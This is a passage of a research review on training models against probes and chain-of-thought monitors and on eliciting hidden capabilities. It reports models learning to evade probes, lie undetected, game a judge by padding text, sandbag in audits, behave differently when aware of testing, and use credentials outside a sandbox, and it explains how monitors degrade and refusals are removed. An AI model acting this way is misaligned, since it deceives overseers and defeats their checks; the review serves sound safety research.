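All the Countdown penalties stopped the model from opening the forbidden file, so the original probe's fall to a balanced accuracy of 0.57 did not mean that the model was still cheating. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so some of the fall could have come from all the scores shifting together.

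The harmfulness experiment compared training through a frozen reader with training through Libon and colleagues' attached probe, which was continuously updated. The frozen reader reduced harmful answers more and kept the original probe usable. In the versions the researchers selected for comparison, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on Mistral and 0.85 on Llama after training through the frozen reader, compared with 0.64 and 0.52 after training through the updated probe. This doesn't contradict Libon and colleagues' monitoring results, which came from refitted probes. Fel and colleagues agree that refitted probes still worked.

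The original probe's AUROC also ended at 0.84 and 0.85 when the reader was the model in training but the score was detached, so freezing the reader was not what protected the probe. Adding an attached probe loss to a run that used only a frozen reader lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. The researchers ran each setting only once, but the same pattern in two models and two tasks is fairly strong evidence that gradients through the score cause most of the damage to the probe.

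Longer training did more damage to the original probe. After 400 updates through a probe, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones, while refitted probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. The loss acted at layer 19, but original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onward, so a developer could not avoid the problem by keeping an old probe for a nearby layer.

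The original probe can still work after a concept's direction has moved a long way. Under the frozen reader, the difference of means for harmfulness rotated by about 50 degrees on Mistral, while the original probe's score stayed at 0.84. This can happen because the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the difference of means.

### Why some models become honest and others don't

A model can end up lying even when the detector is frozen and no gradient flows through its score. Cundy and Gleave used such a detector, and most of their GRPO runs with weak detectors still ended in lying. In that experiment, an undetected lie always earned more reward than the truth, so honesty was never the highest-reward strategy.

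Honesty was much easier to learn in Countdown, which may be why probe penalties worked better there than on Wong and colleagues' programming problems. Prasad and colleagues' model also had an easy way to be honest, since it could withdraw a doubtful claim.

Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner tested the other extreme in an experiment that Wehner and Fritz discuss. They rewarded models for producing harmful text without a high probe score, so the models could earn the reward only by evading the probe. The models learned to evade ordinary linear probes, but probes that used attention or took the highest score in a text were harder to evade. When Gupta and Jenner ran the same text through the original and trained models, about 30% of the effect remained. Most of the effect therefore came from changes in what the models wrote, but their activations had also changed, even though no gradient passed through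 the probe.

This result suggests that a probe penalty may add to the ordinary shift in activations when honest solutions are very hard to find. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it added nothing, but their hard-coding task always had an honest solution, since the model could write a proper function.

### Labels for a refitted probe

Refitted probes worked in almost all of these experiments on language models, but the researchers had reliable labels. They knew which tool calls opened a forbidden file, or had public datasets of harmful and harmless answers. A developer who is unsure whether a model still cheats may not have such labels.

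Using the old probe to label training data for a new one would copy the old probe's mistakes. Suppose a model cheats 100 times and the old probe catches 60. A new probe trained on those labels learns to classify the other 40 as honest. If the researcher also tests the new probe on labels from the old one, it could score perfectly and still miss all 40.

Libon and colleagues updated their probes throughout training, each time running the same 1,500 labelled answers through the current model. This avoids labelling the model's new answers, but a probe fitted on old text may miss a new kind of bad behaviour. Their dishonesty probes had an AUROC of 0.98 or more on data like the examples they were fitted on, but only 0.73 on the MASK questions before training and about 0.7 afterwards.

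The labels also have to cover the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. In Taufeeque and colleagues' runs without a penalty, general deception probes were bad at detecting hard-coding even when the researchers fitted them after training. Only a probe fitted on examples of hard-coding detected it perfectly, and someone has to know about hard-coding to collect those examples.

Duan found a way to make an old probe work on an updated model without labels, by aligning the updated model's activations with the original's. In a targeted test, this fixed all 111 failures that needed repair. But the models in that test had gone through ordinary updates that didn't train them to lower a probe's score, so the test doesn't show whether the repair would work on a model trained against the probe.

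## Should developers train on interpretability signals?

Developers of the most capable models may not have the reliable labels needed to refit a probe after training, so researchers disagree about whether these developers should train on probes at all.

### The case for a ban

The best-known argument against training on interpretability signals is Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its outputs, never on the methods it uses to produce them or on the interpretability techniques used to study those methods. He reasons that developers need these techniques to detect misbehavior, and that training on them teaches the model to defeat them.

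He also quotes a 2022 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, says that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

People who share this concern often compare interpretability to a test set, the examples researchers keep out of training to check what a model has learned. A rough calculation shows how training on the test could make a pass less reliable. Suppose one training run in five produces a deceptive model, and a test catches 90% of deceptive models without ever flagging an honest one. A model that passes then has a 2.4% chance of being deceptive. If training on the test makes deceptive models half as common but leaves the test catching only 20% of them, that chance rises to 8.2%. With the test still catching only 20%, training would have to cut the share of deceptive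 models from 20% to about 3% to bring the chance back down to 2.4%.

The ban is hard to follow completely. If developers fix only the loopholes that a monitor reveals, they may push the model towards loopholes the monitor can't detect. Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model as some pressure to evade the monitor. But the amount of pressure matters, and rejecting a finished model a few times applies less of it than using the monitor's score on every attempt during reinforcement learning.

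### From written reasoning to activations

Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI paper about chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI found that a monitor reading the CoT could detect cheating on coding tasks far more accurately than one that saw only the model's actions. Adding the monitor to the reward initially made the model more capable without more cheating. With further training, the model learned to cheat while writing harmless-looking reasoning. OpenAI recommended against putting strong optimisation pressure on CoTs.

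The argument also applies to probes in one respect. Reinforcement learning favours any attempt that earns a high reward, whether the monitor gave the attempt a low score for cheating because it was honest or because the monitor failed to detect the cheating.

Reinforcement learning directly changes the probability of every word in a chain of thought (CoT), because the CoT is text the model generates. If a probe's score is detached, so that no gradient flows through it, training changes the activations less directly, though they can still shift as a side effect. A model may also stop writing down its reasoning, and then no monitor can recover it from the CoT. The model still computes every answer through its activations, so a developer with good labels can look for a concept there again even if training makes it harder to read.

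The benefit of protecting CoTs is also more obvious, since people can read them without special tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, notes in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that standard models can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without a CoT. Monitoring the CoT therefore works best against harms that require complex reasoning and misses those that don't. Probes might catch some of the harms it misses, which is a reason to protect probes too.

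Even training only on outputs doesn't guarantee that a monitor will keep working. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways the monitor can fail. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe answer more likely, because each word depends on the ones before it, so training reinforces both.

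### The case for more research

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Wong's co-authors, supports research on training with interpretability signals but does not endorse using it in frontier models. Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that some goals are easier to specify through a model's internals than through its behaviour. One example is whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. All training relies on imperfect measures of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept measures of behaviour but reject measures of internals.

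He also doubts that interpretability is already a good enough test to justify protecting it regardless of the tradeoffs. At the time, he trusted no existing lie detector and considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, to be experimental.

A commenter on the post replied that the order of the tests matters. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check the CoT, and if the CoT becomes unreliable, they can check the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques, so if linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or activation decoders might still work.

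Nanda also compared probes with reward models, which often end in a linear head. Like a linear probe, the head computes a score w·z + b, where z is the final layer's activation. Developers have trained models on such scores without any obvious disaster for interpretability. However, a reward model is normally a separate network, so it is more like a probe on a frozen model that reads the trained model's output than a probe on the trained model's own activations. Developers also didn't depend on reward models to detect deception, so it mattered less if a model learned to exploit them.

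Nanda expects probes to work best when the model has an acceptable alternative to cheating, and the Countdown results fit this expectation. A probe has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well. But if honest work also earns the reward, the probe only has to make cheating less attractive than honesty.

He is more worried about refitting a probe repeatedly during training, because this pushes the model to become unreadable to probes in general. He acknowledges that refitting would probably make the training more effective. There is some evidence for both points. Libon and colleagues reduced harmful answers only when they kept updating the probe, and very frequent refitting in Fel and colleagues' small artificial network produced a concept that linear probes could barely read.

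### Separating beliefs from desires

Steven Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but thinks a different design could avoid the problem (*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). His example is human compassion. People can feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so he argues that the brain's reward system must respond to something in their learned beliefs.

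In Byrnes's simplified picture, beliefs are like a vector z, and desires are a linear score w·z that rates each thought or plan as good or bad. Reward changes w, but z is updated only to improve predictions, so the reward system can read z but can't directly train it to become misleading. In a language model, the same training can change both w and z.

In February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. The reward won't directly create a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the alarm, but if the system happens to think of one and it succeeds, the system will learn to repeat it. A detached probe score has the same weakness.

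One commenter suggested imitating this separation by letting probe-based rewards update only the parameters responsible for desires. It is unclear whether language models have such parameters, or whether developers could create them without making the models less capable. Byrnes himself notes that human social instincts often fail to make people behave well.

### Goodfire's proposal

Goodfire makes its public case for training on interpretability signals in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by its chief scientist, Tom McGrath. He describes current training as guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. He wants developers to see what each example would teach the model and choose which lessons to keep.

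His illustration is a text that solves a maths problem in pirate-speak. Training on many such texts would improve the model's maths but also make it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. For direction i, it calculates

cᵢ = average over tokens of fᵢ (dᵢ · g),

where dᵢ is the direction, fᵢ is how strongly it is active, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. This closely resembles the gradient-times-input measure in the reliance penalty, but covers many concepts at once. A language model's descriptions of the directions then help a developer identify the ones related to pirates.

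Simply removing those directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model still learns the same thing in another way. McGrath says that other methods avoid this by "not fighting backprop", which means not working against what the training data push the model to learn. He cites Goodfire's hallucination experiment, in which the probes used for the reward could still detect hallucinations after training.

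A critic in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion of the essay, replied that choosing among lessons is safe only if developers know and correctly interpret all of them, because otherwise the training pressure moves to the parts they don't understand. The objection is serious because sparse autoencoders describe activations incompletely and their labels can be wrong. But it doesn't show that selective training would do more harm than ordinary training, which also teaches lessons that nobody has examined.

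McGrath recognises that training on interpretability conflicts with using it as a test set, a plan he associates with *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a final test could use slower ones, including LatentQA, Activation Oracles and AI agents that investigate a model. He concedes that shared assumptions may limit the tools' independence, and that any solution would need extensive testing before use in a frontier training run. Existing activation decoders are also often wrong, so they would currently make a weak final test.

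### Do different monitors fail together?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a less restrictive rule than Mowshowitz's. He suggests that developers keep some test of what a model is really thinking and not train on it or anything remotely similar. This would allow some training on probes, as long as the remaining test stays independent.

Suppose the developer in the earlier calculation trains on the first test but not on a second, which also catches 90% of deceptive models. If training halves the number of deceptive models and leaves the second test unaffected, a model that passes the second test has a 1.1% chance of being deceptive. If training also reduces the second test's catch rate to 50%, the chance is 5.3%. If the developer trained on neither test and the two tests' errors were independent, a model that passed both would have a 0.25% chance of being deceptive.

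*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026), a preliminary study from Aether Research, is the best evidence so far on whether training against one monitor weakens another. The study trained Qwen3-8B on the hard-coding task from Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, with a penalty based on the score from either a probe or a language-model judge. The weaker judge, Claude Haiku 3, had an AUROC of about 0.9 on example cheats, and the stronger one, DeepSeek-chat, had about 0.99. The probes used the frozen original model's activations on the trained model's text, so any decline in their accuracy came from changes in that text.

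Training against a probe made all the judges worse at separating cheating from honest code, perhaps more than it affected the other probe. Training against the weaker judge also made the probes worse, while training against the stronger one made most other monitors better. The monitors got slightly worse even when training included no penalty, but subtracting that decline does not remove the pattern.

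In one run, the model learned to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect, which fooled the weaker judge. When the stronger judge could also see the reasoning, it rated honest code as suspicious too, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes could no longer separate cheating from honest code at all.

These results suggest that although detached scores avoid the direct damage caused by sending gradients through a probe, the model may instead learn to write text that misleads several monitors at once. A commenter on Nanda's post had guessed that evasion learned through reinforcement learning would work against more probes than evasion learned by sending gradients through one. Wehner and Fritz found that held-back probes remained accurate after training against other probes, but that was a small toxicity experiment and all the monitors were probes.

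The Aether study used one model and one task, with wide margins of error. It also didn't measure whether two monitors miss the same cases, which matters even if training weakens neither. Its researchers recommend that anyone relying on a held-out monitor have evidence or a theoretical reason to expect it to keep working after training. Checking the monitor several times during a run could reveal a decline early, but repeatedly changing the training in response would gradually turn the monitor into another training target.

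### Conditions for using probes in training

Experiments with probe rewards suggest precautions such as blocking gradients through the score, reading activations from a frozen model, using a strong KL penalty, and choosing tasks with an honest way to earn the reward. Developers also need a separate measure of behaviour, and the Aether results suggest testing whether that measure is independent. These precautions may still fail, since Wong and colleagues' model learned to evade a detached probe.

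*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes evaluating the model as it was before any training on interpretability signals. A company would also have to make that version as widely available as the new one. This would preserve a clean point of comparison, but testing the old version can't reveal problems that appear only in the new one. Releasing the old version could also be dangerous if the later training had removed harmful behaviour.

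*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively favours being more open to training on proxies for good behaviour, while accepting that this partly selects for hidden misbehaviour. Whether the benefit outweighs that risk may depend on the behaviour being trained. Nanda is less concerned about using probes to improve coding style or adapt to a user's culture than about using them to make a model safe. He notes that preventing reward hacking serves both kinds of goal, and that using probes for it could damage developers' ability to detect deception in general.

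### Commercial incentives and stated policies

Mowshowitz warns that developers have short-term reasons to train on monitors. A model that triggers fewer alarms looks better immediately, while other people may bear much of the harm if the alarms stop working. A commenter on Nanda's post made the related complaint that companies will adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, when they should first have to show that it doesn't.

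Critics also worry about Goodfire's incentives. Harry Booth's *TIME* article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026) reports that Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation and rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies. Goodfire also advertises partnerships with companies that train foundation models, the large general models that others build products on.

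Nanda doubted that Goodfire's plan was to sell training methods to frontier developers. He counted only about five possible customers, thought each could reproduce a good method itself, and did not expect any of them to pay more than about $25 million. McGrath had made similar points. One critic was relieved but couldn't see how else investors expected to make their money back.

Frontier developers have stated clearer positions on CoTs than on activations. Besides OpenAI's recommendation, Mowshowitz quotes a statement that Anthropic also had a policy of not training on CoTs. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to "look nice".

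Companies don't always follow such policies. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes technical errors that exposed CoTs to the training signal. One affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error affected fewer of Opus 4.6's training episodes. Anthropic also exposed Opus 4's CoTs, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so. A rule against training on probes would also need checks, since an accidental connection to the reward might be just as hard to notice.

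As far as is known, frontier companies use activations mainly for monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) presents probes as a way to detect misuse of Google's models, and Booth reports that Anthropic uses them to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. In February 2026, Nanda described the convention as training on behaviour, avoiding training on chains of thought, and not bothering with internals. He expected this to continue for some time because frontier training software is hard to change. A commenter disagreed, estimating that adding a probe to the reward would take at most a few days. Nanda conceded that this would be easier than sending gradients through a probe.

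### Evidence that could change minds

Critics would want to see that a monitor kept out of training still catches misbehaviour afterwards. The Aether researchers are considering measuring this directly, by how often a held-out monitor misses a cheating model at the end of training. An outside auditor could run this test with secret probes and examples, so that the developer could neither train on them nor keep adjusting the model until it passed. The auditor would still need to know which models were cheating, for example by planting the behaviour in some of them.

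Nanda would not abandon the method because of obfuscation alone. Critics would also have to show that the method had broken the tests without removing the bad behaviour, or that the tests it broke were useful and important. Byrnes would endorse the method for language models only if interpretability were so complete that no bad thought could go undetected, which he considers unlikely. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* says that lie detectors could help to train models if they proved robust to optimisation, but that research has not reached that point.

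Both sides also need results from larger models. According to Booth, Goodfire has tested its newest methods only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more accurate. Researchers could test this by repeating the Countdown experiment on models of increasing size and measuring how well held-out monitors work as well as how often the models cheat. If cheating fell but the monitors failed more often as the models grew, that would support the critics.

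## Can these tools bring out capabilities a model does not normally show?

Developers who train against a probe want a behaviour to disappear, while safety testers often want to know the most a model can do. A model that fails a test of hacking skills may pass it under other conditions. Elicitation is any method that gets a model to show knowledge or skill that ordinary prompting does not bring out. Testers can use better prompts or ordinary fine-tuning for this, as well as steering and activation decoders.

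### Four explanations for a poor score

A model that scores badly on a set of programming problems may lack the ability to solve them. It may also have the ability but refuse the requests or give poor answers on purpose (sandbagging). Or the tester may have written a poor prompt. Even a detail that seems irrelevant can make a model's answers worse. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

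| Explanation | What the tester sees at first | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Wrong answers | Scores stay low with many prompts and after fine-tuning on a few correct examples |
| The model refuses | Open refusals | A version without refusal training does well on the same test |
| The model sandbags | Plausible but poor answers | Scores jump after very little training, and the poor answers appear only in some conditions, such as when the model recognises a test |
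| The prompt is poor | Poor or badly formatted answers | Scores jump after a better prompt or very little training, whether or not the model recognises a test |

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. To test translation from French, a tester could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but could not put a French dictionary in the prompt.

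One successful prompt proves that the model has the ability, but even a hundred failures are inconclusive because another prompt might have worked.

### What the LatentQA experiment measured

Pan and colleagues tested whether LIT, their decoder-based training method, could bring out harmful capabilities in Llama-3-8B. They judged the trained model's responses harmful for all 30 harmful requests in their test and for 87% of the 30 benign ones. Prompting produced no harmful responses. They present the method as a way to audit models.

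The result for harmful requests shows that LIT can remove refusal almost completely. If the true rate were only 90%, a score of 30 out of 30 would happen about 4% of the time.

Removing refusal can't explain the result for benign requests, because the model had nothing to refuse. The training must also have made the model inclined to produce harmful material that nobody had asked for. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do for a malicious user would not want the method to add such an inclination.

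Neither result measures how dangerous the model is. Pan and colleagues judged the responses by hand, and their main text reports no check that the content was correct or useful. A judge could reasonably call instructions harmful because of their purpose, even if they contained too many errors to work, so a model with no specialist knowledge could score 100%.

A test of a dangerous capability needs a task that a willing model would still fail if it lacked the capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes one, a simulated covert influence campaign scored by how effectively the model plans and runs it. To keep refusals from affecting the result, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant of the model with reduced safety training. The variant outperformed Claude Opus 5 but fell slightly short of Claude Mythos 5.1. Testing such a variant separates inability from refusal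 without steering, but only a developer, or someone with permission to retrain the model, can make one.

### Models locked with a password

To measure how well an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning them to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a weak model's answers to the same kind of question when it didn't. In the programming version, a seven-billion-parameter model wrote code like a one-billion-parameter model's unless the prompt included the password.

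The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training repeatedly on a single correct example often recovered most of it, and 512 examples worked little better than four. One solved problem can't teach a model to solve hundreds of others, so the ability must already have been in the weights.

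Bringing out a model's ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers are more informative and harder to memorise. A choice among four letters contains at most two bits of information, and a model can memorise a few such answers without changing how it answers other questions.

Training on one group of problems also improved performance on other groups, and unlocked abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. But the quality of the examples mattered. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but never reached the performance it had with the password, no matter how many examples it got.

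Human testers could face the same problem with a model more capable than they are, because they couldn't write good enough examples. If they can still recognise a good answer, they could use reinforcement learning instead. It recovered most of the hidden performance in these experiments, as long as the examples used to start it were not too poor.

Password-locking also lets researchers check whether a model already had an ability before fine-tuning, by entering the password. This was unclear in several studies from 2023, which undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning on very few examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that such training might reintroduce an ability instead of revealing it.

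### An audit at the UK AI Security Institute

Recovering a hidden ability is easier when the tester knows it exists. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could tell which models were hiding abilities. They split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to identify the sandbagging ones without knowing how the red team had made them.

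Two of the five models sandbagged, both based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on almost everything unless it was given a password. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string of text. It did well when the tool descriptions had two-space indentation, which served as its password, and badly when they had the usual four.

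The other three models were honest but odd. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was.

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 hours working with transcripts, prompts and probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, suspected all three honest models, and named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. It then caught Cedar and cleared Maple but no longer suspected Oak, so it classified two of the five correctly.

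The table combines results from the game with analyses that the researchers did afterwards, when they knew the answers.

| Method | Where a model sandbagged | Where no model sandbagged |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Oak gained 8 points on the puzzles; Cedar gained less than two honest models did | Similar gains, even from irrelevant prompts |
| Deception probes | High scores for Cedar, no useful signal for Oak | False alarms for Baobab and Maple |
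| Random noise in the weights | Best accuracy 1.09 times the original | 1.04 times the original |
| Fine-tuning on one example of the same task | All the hidden performance recovered; Oak gained 35 points | Two models gained 10 points on one task each; much larger gains at tic-tac-toe |
| Fine-tuning on an example of another task | Cedar improved, Oak did not | One model gained 10 points |
| Training not to refuse | No gain | No gain |

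Fine-tuning on one correct example recovered hidden ability much more reliably than the other methods did. The blue team failed to recover Oak's hidden ability during the game only because it ran out of time to try this on the capture-the-flag puzzles. Training Oak on other tasks didn't help because it sandbagged only on the puzzles.

Even so, the size of a gain doesn't reliably show how much a model was sandbagging. Oak gained 35 points from one example but only 13 from its password, so most of the gain must have come from something other than ending the sandbagging. The example may have shown Oak how to use the tools better. The researchers also kept the stage of training that scored best on the evaluation, which tends to exaggerate gains. At tic-tac-toe, almost any model could score nearly 100% by copying winning moves, because the opponent always played the same way.

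Honest models can improve for the same reasons, which makes sandbagging hard to distinguish from poor prompting. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning every model on correct examples before measuring its capabilities, even if no one suspects it of sandbagging. This gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but it doesn't tell the developer whether the model was hiding its ability, which matters for deciding how far to trust it elsewhere.

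The blue team trained the models to comply with harmful requests, but this did not stop the sandbagging. Refusals fell almost to zero, while performance on the other tests usually declined. Such training had recovered hidden performance in earlier research, including a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues think the results may differ because the earlier training data were closer to the tests. Their result is another reason not to treat the LatentQA experiment as a measure of what a model can do.

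### Where probes helped and failed

The probes did better than anything else in the first phase. The blue team fitted them on true and false statements that each model read after being told to be honest or dishonest. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests and fell when Cedar saw its password. The difference remained when the researchers compared only correct answers or only wrong ones, so the probes were detecting more than mistakes.

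The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on their scores. It had no labelled examples of real sandbagging to check the probes against, and many of Baobab's high scores came from double negatives and repeated options. The red team had trained in these habits because it had seen them trigger deception probes before. Maple's false alarm occurred because the blue team used a small, unrepresentative set of ordinary conversations as a baseline, and it disappeared with a larger set.

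The rules did not allow the red team to train its models against probes, so the audit shows how probes perform when nobody has optimised against them directly. A developer who had used similar probes in training could expect worse results.

After the game, the researchers also examined both sandbagging models with sparse autoencoders. Some of the most active directions seemed to concern programming errors, hedging and refusal. But the original Llama model would have looked suspicious too, because its most active direction during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although it had refused nothing. Taylor and colleagues suggest steering along such directions next, since a rise in the test score would be stronger evidence of sandbagging than a direction's label.

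Cedar and Oak may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Such a model might perform well when it suspects it is being trained and sandbag again later. It could also defeat reinforcement learning by never showing the ability. Even if one attempt in a thousand succeeded and the model made 32 attempts at each task, only about 3% of these groups of attempts would include a success, and the rest would leave nothing to reinforce. But a model that has to work out when to sandbag might do so in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. The red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform without such reasoning.

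### Reading secrets with a decoder

Hidden knowledge may not affect a test score. Karvonen and colleagues tried their Activation Oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep three kinds of secret. In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about a secret word but never says it. In the second test, other versions of the same model assume the user is a man or a woman and deny knowing this. In the third, a version of Llama-3.3-70B follows encoded instructions without revealing them.

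The decoder read activations from a prompt that didn't contain the secret in readable form, then answered a direct question about the secret, such as what the word was. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On the encoded instructions, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

Activation steering was one of the earlier tools, but it was not the best of them on any of the three tests, so it recovered at most 4% of the Taboo words. The best earlier tool for Taboo and the encoded instructions was the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the model directly into probabilities for the next token. Prompting was a stronger baseline. The most effective prompt made the model continue the user's message from words such as "The secret is…", and the decoder matched or beat it on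 only two of the three tests.

The decoder is easier to use than the earlier tools because it needs only one question, while they needed up to four steps adjusted to each test. But it gets about four out of five Taboo words wrong, so an auditor would have to treat its answers as leads and check them by other means. The tests also concern facts and instructions, and finding a secret word is little evidence of whether a model can carry out a long task.

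Karvonen and colleagues also gave the decoder the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The decoder could often identify the topic of the advice, such as risky investments, even though the prompt was innocuous. An auditor who has both versions of a model can use this method to look for changes without knowing what to test for.

### Steering a model's awareness of being tested

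A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Developers can try to measure the difference by weakening the model's internal representation of being tested, repeating the test, and comparing the results.

Anthropic used several interpretability methods, including activation oracles, in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying the model. The inhibition had little effect on Anthropic's other tests. Similar steering raised deception more in the later Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

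Anthropic offers two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than the ordinary tests suggest. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. It would then do the same with real users, and steering would have removed a working defence. Mowshowitz says it should not be very hard to find out which interpretation is right. One way would be to check whether the representation is also active when real users attempt misuse.

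A strong push could also cause the change by disrupting the model in ways unrelated to the concept. Pushes of the same size along unrelated directions would show how much of the increase to expect from disruption alone. The steering may also be incomplete. Mowshowitz reports that steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often, but in at least some settings had little effect on awareness of being tested that the model did not put into words.

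This problem of interpretation is less serious for skills. If a steered model solves many more problems on a test with checkable answers, it must have had most of the ability already, since one added vector can't contain hundreds of solutions. A vector can easily contain an inclination, though, so when a steered model agrees to something harmful, the experiment shows that its activations can produce that behaviour but doesn't measure how often they would do so without steering.

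More recent Claude models detect tests more often. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, though so far this has had only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did not always mention it when it was aware of being tested, so a search for remarks about tests would miss some cases.

The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, appeared in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that they were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

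Anthropic also has an investigator use interpretability tools to review transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scores each transcript. A high score means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped what it did. Mythos 5.2 scored high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might be more careful, or it might take more risks because it thinks the situation isn't real.

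Another of Anthropic's tests shows why the missing estimate matters. The company ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment they were not supposed to leave. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The newer model may be better behaved, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Test awareness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1 but used outside credentials or files in only 3.3% of scenarios. However, the awareness scores come from different tests, so repeating the sandbox scenarios with awareness suppressed would provide better evidence.

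Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its listed limitations include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger, and awareness of being tested more common, than the company believes.

### Access to the weights

The most effective methods for recovering hidden abilities need the most access to the model. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try new prompts, but prompting was the least reliable method in the UK audit. Fine-tuning on one example requires the weights or a developer-approved fine-tuning service. Probes, activation decoders and steering require the activations, which outsiders can normally get only for models with public weights. An outside auditor of a closed model therefore depends on the developer to provide this access or run the tests.

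Everyone has this kind of access to an open-weight model, including people who want to misuse it. The cost is low, at least for small models. Karvonen and colleagues published a demonstration that extracts secret words from models trained to hide them, and it runs on a free graphics processor.

The main argument for publishing these methods is that they help auditors more than attackers. An attacker with the weights can already remove refusals by ordinary fine-tuning on very few examples, without training a decoder. Decoders and probes can help an auditor decide what to look for when nobody knows which ability or secret is hidden. The main argument against publishing is that LIT works from a description of the desired behaviour, so an attacker doesn't have to collect examples. LIT can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, but it could make existing knowledge easier to reach.

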